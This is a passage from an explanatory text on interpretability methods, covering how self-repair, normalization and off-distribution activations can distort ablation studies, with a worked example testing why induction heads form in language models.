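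If a trained network scores the same as a random one, that counts against the origin claim but leaves the usefulness claim open, since the random layers in Zhong and Andreas's transformers were useful. Controls can also show that a measure is too easy to satisfy, as random directions did for the cross-talk floor. A baseline has to match the task the network was trained on, and the baseline for 100 functions and 50 neurons did not.

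### When later parts compensate

Ablation tests whether a component is useful now, but later parts of the network often behave differently once it is removed. Researchers measure this with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. An attention head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes in later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

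Dropout is a natural functional explanation for backup heads. It switches off random parts of the network at each training step, so a network with backups would have a lower loss. The paper that first reported backup heads in GPT-2 suggested this explanation. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later feed-forward blocks lowered the answer's logit by less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

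Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would make backups useful even without dropout. Gould and Lewontin criticized the habit of replacing one failed functional explanation with another, but McGrath and colleagues are clear that theirs is only a conjecture. Researchers could test it by looking for such breakages in closely spaced checkpoints.

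Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the effect to something that is not a backup at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's overall size. A head's output tends to point partly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually makes the stream smaller, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. If S falls to S′ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

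(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other part has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is rough. They limited each percentage to between 0 and 100, so cases where normalization made things worse counted as zero. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's effect and normalization restored 30%, normalization would account for half of the self-repair.

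Another part of the effect comes from neurons that normally oppose a head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is this kind of opposition, already present in the intact model.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition when models process ordinary text. In five of seven model families, layers partly cancelled what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped cancelling it and sometimes wrote in the same direction, which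 would look like self-repair in an ablation. The two families without the pattern were GPT-2 and Phi, whose architectures include dropout, so dropout does not seem to produce it.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. They leave open whether this correction is efficient or a consequence of the architecture. If changing the architecture reduced both the correction and the loss, that would favour the architectural explanation.

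Some compensation does come from other heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, while the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero. But these heads may not exist to serve as backups. Rushing and Nanda point out that the "backup" heads in the name task do the same job as the main heads on other text. Perhaps several heads can do the job and the later ones act only if it is still undone, which would make self-repair a byproduct of having several capable heads.

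Compensation can hide a useful component, whatever its cause. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the two of them. Removing both reveals this dependence, and so does forcing A to 1 when the input is 0, because the output then becomes 1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by removing a main circuit and then testing which other components have become important.

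### Activations that no input would produce

An ablation can also put a network in a state that no input could cause. Training adjusts the later layers to the combinations of activations that real inputs produce, so the network's behavior in such a state may reveal little about what the ablated part normally does.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the head's output. Researchers usually replace it with zeros, with its average, or with the head's output on another text. Rushing and Nanda compared these for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. The norm of the residual stream fell on 100% of those tokens with zeros, 98.75% with the average and 90.66% with another text. For a different head, in the last layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. Only normalization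 could have caused this, since no other component came after that head.

Overwriting a component can also exaggerate its importance, as happened when researchers deleted a language model's dominant outlier channel. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros as replacement values or holding the normalization factor at its original value. Replacement values taken from other text can add misleading information, so researchers should average over many replacements.

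### An order of testing

Saphra's grid classifies evidence by its type. When planning experiments, it also helps to put the cheap tests first:

1. Name the claim and a rival explanation, and find a result on which they disagree.
2. Measure the pattern in a suitable control, such as a randomized copy of the network.
3. Ablate the component with more than one kind of replacement, do the same to similar components, and then remove likely backups as well.
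4. Remove the supposed benefit from training and see whether the component still forms.
5. Repeat the tests with other seeds and on unfamiliar inputs.

A component that fails the third test may still have formed because it once lowered the loss, like a vestigial structure. The fourth test checks for that possibility, so it can be worth running even when ablating the component does no harm.

### Induction heads from start to finish

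Researchers have tried nearly all of these tests on induction heads. The claim being tested is that training builds these heads because copying from earlier text lowers the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual evidence. Removing the heads from a small model impairs its ability to learn from context, and the heads appear abruptly in training just as that ability improves. A rival explanation is that they are a byproduct of some more general ability to match tokens, in which case they should form even when copying doesn't lower the loss.

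The standard test for induction heads uses a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. In the second half, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token in the first half. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores of 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small models, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. This control is slightly too easy to beat, because the best of many random heads will score higher than a typical one. The best head in an untrained copy would be a fairer comparison, though it is very unlikely to approach 0.9.

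*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero in a task with artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and became much worse in one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference, so the use of zeros probably did not cause the drop.

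Results for single heads are less clear. *Reading Without a Reader* compared removing the top induction head with removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the induction head did significantly more damage in three models, but the effect was weak or not significant in GPT-2 models, where other induction heads may have been enough for copying. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage, so induction heads are only part of what makes copying possible. These experiments used artificial copying tasks, so a claim about the training loss also needs a measurement on ordinary text.

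*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) comes close to the retraining test by giving models a built-in copying mechanism. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. Most of the heads didn't form when the built-in mechanism already provided the benefit, much as gates prevented attention sinks. This is strong evidence against the byproduct explanation for most induction heads. The remaining four might serve another purpose or handle copying that the built-in mechanism misses.

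Researchers can also remove the benefit without changing the architecture. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that leaves a token out of the loss if the model could have predicted it by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. This excludes 31.7% of the training tokens, so a control should exclude the same number at random. Without that control, a shortage of induction heads might only reflect less training.

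The last step is partly done. High scores in eight different models make it very unlikely that the result is an accident of one seed, and random tokens are about as unfamiliar as text can be. But the retraining experiments should be repeated with several seeds, especially to see whether about four heads always remain.

### Models too large to retrain

Most of these tests remain practical for the largest models. Méloux and colleagues note that controls on a trained network need no retraining, and some take no more computation than a single pass through it. Twenty randomized copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

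Comparing ordinary training, training without copyable tokens and training without random tokens takes nine complete training runs, with three seeds for each condition. The compute for a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, needs about 10,000 times as much compute per run. A developer will rarely pay for nine frontier-scale runs to explain one component, and outside researchers cannot afford them.

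In practice, researchers have to retrain small models. They then have to check whether the large one behaves similarly, because results can change with size. The 3-billion-parameter model kept some of its ability without induction heads, while the smaller ones lost all of it.

An option that takes less compute is to continue training a large model from a late checkpoint with the supposed benefit removed. If the component fades, the loss was probably maintaining it, though this would not show that the loss produced it. The component could still take a long time to fade. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by 0.003% per step and takes about 33,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size.
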